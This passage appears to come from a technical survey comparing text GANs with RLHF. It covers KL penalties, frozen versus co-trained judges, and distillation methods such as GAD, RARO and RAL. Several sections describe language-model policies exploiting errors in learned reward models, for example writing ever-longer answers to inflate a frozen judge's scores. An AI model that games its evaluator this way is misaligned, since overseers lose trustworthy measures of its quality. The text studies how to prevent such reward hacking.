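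| β = 0.2 | 0.00, 0.03, 0.97 | 2.79 | 1.97 | −0.93 |

Weakening the penalty makes true quality rise and then fall, just as training for longer does. The penalty does not depend on which of the judge's scores are wrong, so it holds back the good second answer by the same rule as the bad third one. It helps only to the extent that the reference model rarely makes the mistakes the judge rewards.

Gao and colleagues' policies improved for a while without a KL penalty before they got worse, which weakens the case that text GANs failed for lack of one. Stopping in time would have given a better model. GAN researchers could stop in time too, but the best settings that Semeniuta and colleagues found made almost no use of adversarial training. A missing penalty could explain why SeqGAN's generator kept getting worse with more training, but not why adversarial training brought so little improvement.

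### The anchor that text GANs already had

Some text GANs also had an anchor. LeakGAN alternated adversarial updates with maximum-likelihood ones, and TextGAIL mixed human texts into its updates, without which its training broke down. InstructGPT used both kinds of anchor, combining its KL penalty with continued training on pretraining text.

The two anchors penalize different mistakes. Maximum likelihood reduces KL(p, π), which averages over human texts, so it penalizes the generator most for leaving out something that people write. The KL penalty uses KL(π, ρ), which averages over the policy's own texts, so it penalizes the policy most for writing something the reference model wouldn't.

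If half of a generator's output is gibberish that scores well, and human writers and the reference model would each produce such text once in a billion times, the likelihood anchor gives a penalty of 0.69 and the KL penalty is about 9.7. If the generator instead almost stops producing a kind of text that makes up half the corpus, cutting it to one in a thousand outputs, the likelihood anchor gives a penalty of 2.8 and the KL penalty is 0.7. The KL penalty therefore protects better against text that exploits the judge, but less well against lost variety.

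In theory, a KL penalty could even have let a text GAN freeze its discriminator. In the earlier example, the corpus had equal shares of weather reports and recipes, but the generator wrote 90% weather reports and 10% recipes, and training it against a frozen discriminator made it write only recipes. Suppose the reward is the discriminator's raw score, log(D/(1 − D)). For a perfect discriminator, this is the log of the ratio of the corpus probability to the generator's starting probability. With the starting generator as the reference model and β = 1, the formula for π* multiplies 0.9 by 0.5/0.9 and 0.1 by 0.5/0.1. Both products are 0.5, so the best policy matches the corpus exactly and the discriminator doesn't have to be retrained.

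The result is fragile because a penalty that is too weak lets the policy overshoot even with a perfect discriminator. At β = 0.5, the best policy writes recipes 90% of the time. A real discriminator also makes errors, and the formula multiplies them into the policy. Staying close to the reference model would also have helped less, because for SeqGAN that model would have been a small recurrent network trained only on short poems or speech paragraphs. Much of the penalty's value in RLHF probably comes from the pretraining that made the reference model worth staying close to.

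### Training recipes that drop the penalty

Recent work on reasoning suggests that the KL penalty is not essential to training language models with a policy gradient. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied recipe for training models to reason at length, omits it on the grounds that such a model has to move far from its starting point. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as its default. A survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists several other projects that did well without the penalty, including Open-Reasoner-Zero and Xiaomi's MiMo. It also describes a test by the Skywork-OR1 project, in which the penalty pulled the policy back toward the reference model until scores on competition mathematics stopped improving.

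DAPO also replaced the reward model with a program that checks the final answer, because policies often exploit reward models. This change made the KL penalty less necessary. As *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains, a reward model learns from the reference model's samples and may be wrong about very different ones, whereas an answer check is just as accurate however far the policy has moved. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model would need.

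Computing the reward with a program also changes the theoretical optimum. If every correct answer earns 1 and every other answer earns 0, any policy that is always correct gets the highest possible reward, so the objective doesn't force the policy toward a single answer.

Some work on reasoning still found the penalty useful. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) started from a model that could already reason well and found that the penalty made long training more stable. The penalty eventually dominated the loss and updates shrank, so the researchers periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. *APO* (2025) reports that a model taking both images and text as input learned faster without the penalty but later got worse at reasoning, while the penalized model kept improving and did better on general tests.

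The penalty in these studies protected the model's existing abilities, which can decline even when every reward is correct. None of these recipes uses a learned judge for training, so they don't show whether RLHF could work without the penalty.

### Whether policy gradients stay close on their own

Another possibility is that reinforcement learning needs little anchoring because it trains on the policy's own samples. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. Its scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. When they fine-tuned the same model on example answers until it did equally well on the new task, it lost much more of its earlier ability. The KL distance from the starting model, measured on the new task, was a good predictor of how much earlier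 ability was lost.

They explain this with a theorem for rewards of 0 and 1. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Keeping only the correct samples gives a policy that produces the two answers in a ratio of three to one, at a KL distance of 0.92 from the model. A policy that always gave the rarer correct answer would earn the same reward at a distance of 2.30. Under idealized conditions, a policy gradient converges to the always-correct policy closest to the model, while fine-tuning on examples from another source could converge to any always-correct policy.

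To find out which part of the method mattered, Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a model only on its own correct samples, without pushing it away from wrong ones. This preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. A method that did push the model away from wrong answers, but took all its answers from outside the model, preserved them no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

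Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the penalty on Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, again with rewards computed by programs. Models trained with the penalty at β = 0.05 improved on the new task and forgot old ones about as much as models trained without it, except when Llama was trained to follow instructions, where the penalty made a difference.

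The theorem does not provide the same assurance when the reward comes from a learned judge. A judge that outputs a continuous score rarely produces ties, so usually only one policy earns the highest reward. That policy always gives the top-scoring answer, so the closest optimal policy is a collapsed one. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained on its own samples without a penalty also drifted a long way, with its KL distance growing roughly with the square of the number of training steps. SeqGAN trained on its own samples too, and its generator became steadily worse at predicting real text.

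### Getting more from an imperfect judge

Recent attempts to prevent over-optimization are a better test of the penalty because they keep the learned judge. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) argues that the judge's errors do the most harm when they put a bad answer above its group's average score, because the policy gradient then makes that answer more likely.

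For each answer, the method calculates how much the judge's final layer would have to change to move the answer's score to the other side of the group average. This is the gap between the answer's score and the group's average score, divided by the distance between the answer's internal features and the group's average features. Answers that need only a small change get a small or even negative weight in the update.

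They tested this on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter policy and a larger reward model as the gold model. The gold model preferred the starting policy's summaries to human ones 16% of the time. Ordinary training with β = 0.01 raised this to only 21%, because quality peaked at a KL distance of about 100 and then fell. Training with the new weights and the same penalty raised it to 60%, which is higher than the ordinary run would have reached even if stopped at its peak.

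During ordinary training, the judge's accuracy on the policy's own answers fell toward 50%, the level of chance, but with the new weights it stayed near 60%. This is good evidence that over-optimization comes from the judge's errors on unfamiliar text, since the judge and the penalty were the same in both runs. The method was not the best in every setting, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model it did no better than ordinary training. It also didn't replace the penalty. When Ono and colleagues cut β to 0.001, quality collapsed with and without the new weights.

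In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to compress each answer into a short summary vector and to leave out information that doesn't help predict preferences. Answers that exploited the reward model tended to have vectors far from those of the starting model's answers. The paper therefore replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on this distance, which lets the policy change its wording as long as its answers' vectors stay close to those of the starting model's answers.

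With an ordinary reward model and no KL penalty, quality fell late in training. Adding the penalty prevented the fall but limited the gains. How much the penalty helped depended on the task. Miao and colleagues compared their full method with ordinary RLHF on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4 to choose the better answer. On prompts that tested harmlessness, where models exploited the reward model most often, their method won 66% to 81% of comparisons against ordinary RLHF without the penalty, but only 34% to 45% against ordinary RLHF with it. On prompts that asked for help, the penalty made ordinary RLHF do somewhat better against their method for Mistral and Qwen, and worse for both Llama models.

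## Generative adversarial distillation: the same judge frozen and co-trained

Another way to stop a policy from exploiting its judge is to keep training the judge on the policy's latest output. Text GANs always did this, whereas the standard RLHF recipe freezes the reward model before training the policy. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared the two arrangements in a modern text GAN and found that the frozen judge did worse. This result counts against one possible explanation of RLHF's success, that a frozen judge gives the policy a fixed target instead of one that moves with every update.

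### How GAD trains

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. The teacher here was GPT-5-Chat, which OpenAI offers only as an online service, so the researchers could collect its answers but not its word probabilities. The usual method in such cases is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers by maximum likelihood. Generative adversarial distillation (GAD) adds a judge that learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The teacher's answers replace the human text used in earlier GANs, and the judge's training labels still record only where each answer came from.

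The students were Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The judge starts as a copy of the student with a new final layer that outputs a single score, D. Ye and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 chatbot prompts and trained as follows:

1. For one pass through the data, fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers. At the same time, train the judge on pairs of teacher and student answers to the same prompts. This is the warmup.
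2. For each prompt in a new batch, sample eight answers from the student and score them with the judge.
3. Update the student by a policy gradient, with the scores as rewards.
4. Pair each of the eight answers with the teacher's answer, update the judge on these pairs, and return to step 2. Steps 2 to 4 continue for two more passes through the data.

The judge's loss is −log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer)), the Bradley-Terry loss that TextGAIL and RLHF also use. The student's update uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that compares answers to the same prompt and so doesn't need a value function. The weight of each answer y in the update is

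A(y) = (D(y) − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Four answers with scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1 get weights of 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Scores a thousand times smaller would give the same weights, so the tiny rewards that stalled SeqGAN would not shrink this update.

GPT-4o graded the results against reference answers it had written, on a scale where 50 means equally good. In each table cell, the first number is for new prompts from the training source, and the second is the average for three other test sets.

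| Model | Before distillation | Fine-tuned on teacher's answers | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 45.8 / 46.0 | 47.5 / 46.2 | 48.9 / 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 / 48.3 | 49.2 / 48.3 | 50.8 / 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 / 49.5 | 50.6 / 49.1 | 52.1 / 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 / 46.6 | 47.6 / 47.4 | 48.1 / 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 / 47.6 | 49.7 / 48.4 | 50.3 / 49.5 |

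The teacher scored 51.7 and 49.8, so the largest student was about level with it. Human raters also favored GAD, which won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time in almost every comparison. Training on real-versus-fake labels therefore beat maximum likelihood, which the text GANs of 2017 to 2019 had failed to do.

Some of GAD's lead may come from the length of its answers, since graders may reward longer ones. On prompts from the training source, the largest GAD student averaged 439 tokens per answer, compared with 329 for the teacher and 319 for the fine-tuned student. Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4o scores to choose which saved version of each model to report, after excluding versions whose answers were too long.

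Two groups have since trained GAD models again as baselines for their own methods, and their results suggest that GAD's advantage over fine-tuning is real but small. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that GAD beat fine-tuning in most settings, but a 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 42.6 with GAD and 43.0 with fine-tuning. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) used three models as graders. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, GAD's average lead over fine-tuning was 0.1, 0.5 or 1.9 points, depending on the grader.

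### The frozen judge

To build the frozen version, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a student on the teacher's answers for one pass. They then trained a judge for two passes to tell this student's answers from the teacher's, and used it as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps, the student began to exploit the judge by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average. The student with the co-trained judge did not fail this way in a run of about 2,400 steps, including the warmup.

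The frozen judge probably failed because its training data contained no overlong answers. It had been trained only to distinguish the teacher's answers from those of a fine-tuned student, and such students wrote answers about as long as the teacher's. If the teacher's answers tended to be more thorough, the judge could have learned to reward length without learning to penalize excessive length. A co-trained judge is trained on the student's first overlong answers as new examples of student writing, so its next updates lower their scores.

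Gao and colleagues' frozen judges, which had learned from preferences, also led to over-optimization. A frozen discriminator has the further problem that its scores go out of date, so even a perfect one leads the policy to the right mixture only at β = 1, as in the earlier example of weather reports and recipes. For other values, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by

(teacher's probability / student's starting probability)^(1/β)

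GAD set the penalty weight β to 0.001. With a frozen judge, if the teacher gives an answer 1% more often than the student, that answer's probability relative to one that both give equally often would grow by a factor of 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. GRPO's rescaling of the rewards changes the exact figure, but the penalty is clearly too weak to prevent overshooting.

The comparison shows that co-training can keep a judge useful when the KL penalty is weak. It doesn't show that a frozen judge would fail under a strong penalty, or that a frozen reward model would fail as quickly as a frozen discriminator. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that freezing the judge is what makes this kind of training stable.

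### Keeping the judge informative

Co-training depended on the student and the judge being well matched. Ye and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen run, which scored 50.8 when both were warmed up first. Without the student's warmup, the score fell to 49.7, which they attribute to the judge distinguishing the student from the teacher too easily. Without the judge's warmup, it fell to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 of plain fine-tuning, because an untrained judge gave little useful feedback.

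A larger judge didn't help either. Pairing the 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter judge lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger judges were more resistant to over-optimization, but those judges had been trained on preferences and then frozen. A larger discriminator may simply become better at recognizing the student's answers, whatever their quality.

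Most of GAD's advantage over fine-tuning alone also depended on the loss function. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 47.5 with fine-tuning alone, 47.9 with GAD using the original GAN's cross-entropy loss, which treats each answer on its own, and 48.9 with GAD using the Bradley-Terry loss. TextGAIL had also lost its lead when its judge scored texts one at a time. One possible reason is that the Bradley-Terry loss and GRPO both ignore any constant added to all the scores for a prompt, so the judge doesn't have to learn how hard each prompt is.

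But the Bradley-Terry loss has its own weakness. It compares the student's answers with the teacher's, whereas GRPO learns only from differences among the student's answers. Cui and colleagues prove that, for a given average student score, the loss is lowest when all the student's answers get the same score. For example, if the teacher's answer scores 2 and two student answers both score 0, the average loss is 0.13. It rises to 0.18 if the student answers score 1 and −1. Training pushes the judge to score the student's answers differently only if some of them look more like the teacher's than others.

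This is a milder form of the saturation that affected SeqGAN. In a full GAD run, Cui and colleagues found that the answers to about 8.5% of prompts had nearly equal scores, with a spread less than 0.15 times the overall spread. The share was about the same at the beginning, middle and end of training. GRPO divides by the spread within each group of answers, so it still gives these groups a full-sized update, but it also magnifies any error in their scores. Doubling the number of answers per prompt barely helped.

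Their remedy adds a term to the judge's loss that spreads the eight scores out, then stretches the larger gaps between them before the student's update. The share of flat groups fell below 2%, and the remaining flat groups all consisted of eight identical answers. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's score rose from 48.4 to 50.2. Spreading the scores without stretching the gaps made this student worse after one pass of adversarial training and better after two, so a wider spread alone doesn't guarantee a better signal.

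### Persistent negatives

Ma and colleagues, at Meta, worked on the moving target itself. They first derived the scores that GAD's judge would learn with unlimited data and capacity. For a single prompt, let τ be the teacher's distribution over answers and q the distribution of the student answers used to train the judge. For two answers i and j, let d be the score of i minus the score of j. The part of the loss that depends on d is

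τ(i) q(j) log(1 + e^(−d)) + τ(j) q(i) log(1 + e^d)

The first term covers pairs in which the teacher wrote i and the student wrote j, and the second covers the reverse. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^d = τ(i) q(j) / (τ(j) q(i)), which holds for every pair when

D(y) = log(τ(y) / q(y)) + a constant for the prompt

With the Bradley-Terry loss, the ideal score from GAD's discriminator is still a ratio of frequencies, as in the original GAN, here how often the teacher gives a response relative to how often the student does. That score changes whenever the student does, so the loss doesn't turn the discriminator into a reward model.

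In Ma and colleagues' example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the current student does the opposite. The ideal judge therefore scores A 2.77 points (log 16) higher than B. But if recent versions of the student gave each answer half the time, the current preference for B may be temporary, and such a large gap could push the student too far toward A. When half of the judge's student examples come from those earlier versions, the mixture is 35% A and 65% B, and the gap shrinks to 2.01 points.

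Training the judge on older answers also keeps it from forgetting how to detect earlier faults. If a student stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer, a judge trained only on the student's newest answers gets no more examples of invented facts. The student could then return to inventing facts without an immediate penalty.

The method keeps a pool of the 4,096 most recent comparisons and draws half of each judge batch from it. The student still trains only on its own new answers, and the judge trains on no more examples in total than in ordinary GAD. The pool covers only about the last 16 updates, so even its older answers are recent.

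Ma and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student and an 8-billion-parameter Llama student. Averaged over four test sets, the pool raised scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD, depending on the student and the grader. Scores were higher with the pool in all 24 combinations of student, grader and test set, but these combinations share prompts and answers, so they are not 24 independent results. The pool also stayed ahead across three training runs for each student.

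The judge also became steadier. Before each of 748 updates, the researchers measured how often it scored the teacher's answer above a new student answer. This accuracy fell below 50% six times in ordinary GAD, with a low of 41%, and only once with the pool, to 46%. These figures come from a single run of each method, and six updates are less than 1% of the total, so the dips themselves can't explain much of the gain.

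In both runs, the judge identified the student's answers with an average accuracy of about 90%, so the student was still failing by the standard of a GAN. Yet GPT-4o had graded a student of the same size almost as highly as the teacher. Apparently an answer can be recognizable as the student's without being much worse than the teacher's, so GAD may succeed without coming close to the equilibrium that GAN theory describes.

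*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses the same protection against forgetting. It trains a generator to insert errors into mathematical solutions and a judge to detect them. Half of the judge's examples are correct steps, and the other half come from current and past generators. The goal there is a better judge, which then helps other models choose among possible steps.

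### Repeated preference collection in RLHF

Many RLHF systems did not keep one judge throughout, which also counts against the claim that RLHF worked because its judge was frozen. OpenAI's 2019 summarization system retrained its reward model during the run and did better than a version with a frozen one. Companies later retrained the reward model in rounds instead of continuously. They froze it while a policy trained, asked raters to compare the new policy's answers, and then trained another reward model.

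Anthropic updated its reward model roughly every week, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They had found that a fixed reward model became unreliable at high scores. To measure this, they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of the two models. Both models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores, a sign that the policy was exploiting that model's errors.

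Bai and colleagues suspected that their reward models had been trained on too few very good answers. They therefore had raters compare answers from their best policies, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. Because RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, they used several versions of the policy at once to keep the new data diverse.

Raters preferred the resulting models, but those models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. A controlled experiment removed both advantages. One 52-billion-parameter policy trained against a reward model fitted to about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models. A second policy's reward model was fitted to the same number of comparisons, split equally among early models, models whose answers a reward model had filtered, and RLHF policies. Raters clearly preferred the second policy.

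This is good evidence that a judge benefits from examples of trained policies' writing. It doesn't quite test co-training, because both reward models were frozen while their policies trained. The newer comparisons may also have helped simply because the answers were better. Those answers were harder to judge, and the final reward model matched raters' preferences on 74% of the early comparisons but only 67% of those from RLHF policies.

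Meta followed a similar schedule for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions. It warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly without examples from the latest policy. For this it cites ColdGANs, a text GAN paper whose first author, Thomas Scialom, was also one of the leaders of the Llama 2 project, so at least one lesson from text GANs passed directly into RLHF.

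Llama 2 also had a problem with forgetting, but in the policy rather than the judge. Its third version was trained only on answers from the second and became worse at writing rhymes. Adding back the best answers from all earlier versions fixed this. Touvron and colleagues saw no sign that their reward model's scores were drifting away from human preferences. They suggest that the repeated updates may have helped, but they didn't compare them with training against one fixed reward model.

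RLHF's rounds still differ from a GAN's co-training because preferences, unlike a discriminator's scores, don't go out of date when the policy changes. RLHF can therefore add new comparisons to the old ones, whereas training a discriminator on old examples pulls it toward an outdated target. In Ma and colleagues' analysis, their pool therefore helps only if it reduces the noise in the judge's scores by more than the error it introduces.

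Freezing the judge between rounds saves labeling work. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls repeated collection of preference labels effective but costly and slow. GAD can update its judge after every batch because its labels need no human annotation. One frozen reward model can be enough for a short run, as InstructGPT showed. But the policy can learn to exploit a frozen judge's errors, and RLHF systems that kept updating their judges worked at least as well. Freezing is more likely a convenience that preference labels allow than the reason RLHF succeeded.

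### A capable student and a stronger teacher

GAD's students could already follow instructions before distillation, and the 14-billion-parameter one started within two points of its teacher. Almost any answer they sampled was coherent, so the judge's scores could reflect finer differences. GAD's success therefore doesn't mean SeqGAN would have worked with a better training schedule.

An earlier attempt with weaker models worked much less well. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also replaced RLHF's reward model with a co-trained discriminator, partly so that the judge would be trained on the policy's latest answers. When they used REINFORCE to train GPT-2 to answer questions, it learned to write short answers like those in the data, but they made less sense than the original model's output. Both the method and the model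 size differed from GAD's, so the weaker starting model is only one possible reason for the worse result.

The reference texts also differed, since SeqGAN learned from a corpus and GAD learned from a stronger model's, GPT-5-Chat's, answers to the same prompts. Training on human preferences had probably shaped those answers, and if so, GAD's judge could learn something about those preferences without any new ratings.

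A judge trained to recognize the teacher's answers is less useful when an answer has to be correct. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition mathematics, with GPT-5.2 as the teacher. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, GAD raised the share of correct answers only from 24% to 28%. The share reached 63% when the teacher graded the student's answers itself, and 65% when the teacher wrote criteria for each problem and checked every answer against them. Hong and colleagues ran GAD as a baseline for their own method, and the teacher's grading supplied far more information than its sample answers did. But the student practiced on its own answers in all three cases, so the large difference must come mainly from what the reward measured.

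## RARO and RAL: real-versus-fake labels as the only reward

GAD's judge, which learned only to recognize the teacher's answers, had barely improved a student at competition mathematics. RARO and RAL achieved larger gains on problems with right and wrong answers, although their judges also learned only to tell where an answer came from. RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization) comes from *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), and RAL (Reinforced Adversarial Learning) from *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026). Both train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on questions with reference answers. No rater compares the model's answers, and no program checks them during training.

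### Why maximum likelihood falls short

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues had argued that text GANs do indirectly what maximum likelihood does directly. Their argument assumes that a program can compute the probability of a reference text. For a model that reasons first, the probability of an answer y to a question x is a sum over every piece of reasoning z that could lead to it:

π(y | x) = Σ π(z, y | x), summed over all z

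There are far too many possible chains of reasoning to sum over. Fine-tuning on the answers alone avoids the sum by training the model to answer without reasoning. A policy gradient also avoids it, since the model samples its own reasoning, but this requires a way to score the answers.

Cai and colleagues derive such a score from likelihood itself. Taking the logarithm of the earlier formula for π*, the best policy under a KL penalty, gives

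log π*(y | x) = log ρ(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z

To make the reference answers more likely under π*, training should move the judge's weights in the direction

(1/β) (E over reference answers of [∇r] − E over π* of [∇r])

The second average comes from log Z, which grows when the answers that π* gives earn higher rewards. If the current policy replaces π*, the update raises the scores of reference answers and lowers the scores of the policy's own answers, much as a GAN trains its discriminator. RARO's final design departs from this derivation in several ways, but the derivation still gives a reason for adversarial training that SeqGAN lacked. SeqGAN's generator had no hidden reasoning, so maximum likelihood could train it directly.

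### How RARO trains

In RARO, one language model plays both parts. As the policy, it reasons about a question and gives an answer. As the critic, which is RARO's name for the judge, it reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, without being told which is which. It reasons about the two answers and then either picks one as the reference or declares a tie. For arithmetic and mathematics, the rewards are:

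| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the reference answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

If the critic's best guess is right with probability p, guessing earns p on average and a tie earns 0.55, so the critic does best to declare a tie whenever p is below 0.55.

The tie option makes the policy's reward less noisy. If the policy's answer is identical to the reference, a critic without this option would have to guess, and the policy would get 1 or 0 at random for the same good answer. The tie option lets the policy get 0.6 every time instead.

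On problems with a single right answer, this is close to using an answer key. A right answer matches the reference and earns 0.6, and a wrong answer earns 0 if the critic detects it. But when the two answers differ, say 12 and 15, the critic may have to solve the problem to tell which is the reference. If it can't and declares a tie, the wrong answer also earns 0.6. During training, the critic came to declare a tie about 70% of the time. The smallest policy got only 41% of the mathematics test problems right, so many of those ties probably involved wrong answers.

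Half of the critic's examples come from a replay buffer that stores all of the policy's past answers, whereas the pool that Ma and colleagues added to GAD holds only recent comparisons. Using one model as both policy and critic saves memory and lets each batch train both together. RARO's training steps took 15% to 32% longer than steps with an answer checker, and it needed more of them.

### RARO's results

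Cai and colleagues first tested RARO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-5 supplied the reference solutions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 2.0% of the test puzzles before training, 40.7% after fine-tuning on the solutions and 54.4% after RARO. Reinforcement learning with a program that checked each answer reached 57.7%.

RARO's lead over fine-tuning came from reasoning. The fine-tuned model scored the same regardless of its token limit, while RARO's accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096. In one example, the RARO model tried 19 expressions that failed before it found 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)), a kind of search the fine-tuned model did not do.

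The second test used DeepMath, a varied set of about 103,000 mathematics problems. This test is harder for the critic because checking an answer often takes as much work as finding one. The table includes the best of the other methods that used no checker. That method rewards reasoning that raises the probability the model assigns to the reference answer.

| Model size | Before training | Fine-tuning | Best alternative | RARO | Answer checker |
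|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| 3 billion | 39.4% | 39.0% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

At every model size, RARO had the highest accuracy of the methods without a checker. It produced 55% to 60% of the improvement that training with a checker did, and this share hardly changed as the models grew. The critic was also useful after training. When the largest model answered each problem 16 times and its critic chose among the answers in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%.

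On poetry, where no checker exists, GPT-5 rated the 7-billion-parameter model's poems above human ones in 25.0% of comparisons, versus 5.9% for fine-tuning.

To see which parts of the method mattered, Cai and colleagues removed them one at a time from the smallest DeepMath run.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
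| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic doesn't reason before its verdict | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the first two changes may have made no real difference. The last two reduced RARO to the level of fine-tuning. A critic that didn't reason eventually output a tie every time, so the policy's reward was constant. Without the replay buffer, the policy cycled through a set of tricks, reusing old ones after the critic had forgotten them. The critic's accuracy began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and it too eventually output only ties. This is saturation again, but here the critic is too uncertain to separate the answers, whereas SeqGAN's discriminator was too confident.

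### How RAL trains

RAL's judge is a separate model, so it can be larger than the generator. It reads a question and one answer, without the reasoning, and outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The generator's reward is the probability the judge assigns to A. SeqGAN used the same kind of reward, but RAL, like GAD, rescales it with GRPO.

When a question has one right answer and the references always give it, this reward can be equivalent to checking the answer. As in the original GAN, the best possible judge scores an answer at p/(p + q), where p and q are the probabilities that the references and the generator give that answer. A wrong answer has p = 0, so it scores 0. The right answer has p = 1, so it scores 0.83 if the generator gives it 20% of the time and 0.53 if the generator gives it 90% of the time. After GRPO's rescaling, either score produces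 the same update as a program that awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A real judge has to learn this from examples. Bou and colleagues suggest that the contest between the two models works as a curriculum. In multiplication, for example, a judge might first learn that 1,234 × 5,678 must be about 7 million. Once the generator's answers are all about the right size, that test no longer separates them from the references. To improve further, the judge has to learn something more specific, such as that the last digit must be 2.

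The curriculum stops working if the judge improves so fast that every generated answer scores near zero. RAL therefore has a gate that pauses the judge's training, but not the generator's, when the judge's recent accuracy exceeds a threshold of 90% for multiplication and 75% for the other tasks. After 20 or 50 skipped updates in a row, depending on the task, RAL updates the judge anyway to keep it current with the generator's answers.

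The largest experiment added a replay buffer and slow judge updates. One copy of the judge trains on new examples, while a second copy scores the generator's answers and follows the first at a distance:

scoring weights ← 0.995 × scoring weights + 0.005 × training weights

If the training copy stopped changing, the scoring copy would need about 138 updates to close half the gap between them, so a sudden change in the judge reaches the generator gradually.

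### Results by judge size

Three of RAL's tasks have answers that a program can check, but Bou and colleagues used those checks only to measure the results. The first task is multiplying two four-digit numbers. The second is Countdown-Code, a version of Countdown with varying targets in which the model writes its expression into a small Python file. The third is working out a molecule's chemical formula from SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as text. For example, ethanol is written CCO in SMILES, and its formula is C₂H₆O.

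For each task, they kept the generator and the training settings the same and changed only the size of the judge.

| Task | Generator | RAL, smaller judge | RAL, larger judge | Checker as reward | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.6 billion | 0.861 (0.6 billion) | 0.949 (4 billion) | 0.938 | 0.005 |
| Countdown-Code | 1.7 billion | 0.718 (1.7 billion) | 0.878 (32 billion) | 0.858 | 0.449 |
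| Chemical formulas | 8 billion | 0.773 (8 billion) | 0.816 (32 billion) | 0.679 | 0.945 |

With the larger judges, RAL did about as well as a checker on the first two tasks, where the small differences were within the margin of error. On multiplication, the judge's accuracy also fell toward 50%, close to what GAN theory predicts. If the references are always right and the generator is right 95% of the time, even a perfect judge would be correct in only 52.5% of cases.

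The chemistry result shows one way a learned judge can beat a checker. When every answer to a question is wrong, a checker gives no signal, but the judge can still score an answer that is off by one hydrogen atom above one that is far off. Its scores did tend to be higher for answers closer to the truth. Bou and colleagues suggest that this partial credit explains why RAL learned faster than the checker-trained model on the chemistry task.

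But plain fine-tuning won that task, 0.945 to 0.816. A model can apparently learn to give a formula directly from the notation without discovering any reasoning, so maximum likelihood again provides the better signal. On multiplication, fine-tuning scored almost nothing because the references contained only the products, so the model had to learn to produce eight-digit answers without any intermediate steps. RAL's large lead there shows the value of practicing with reasoning more than that of real-versus-fake labels.

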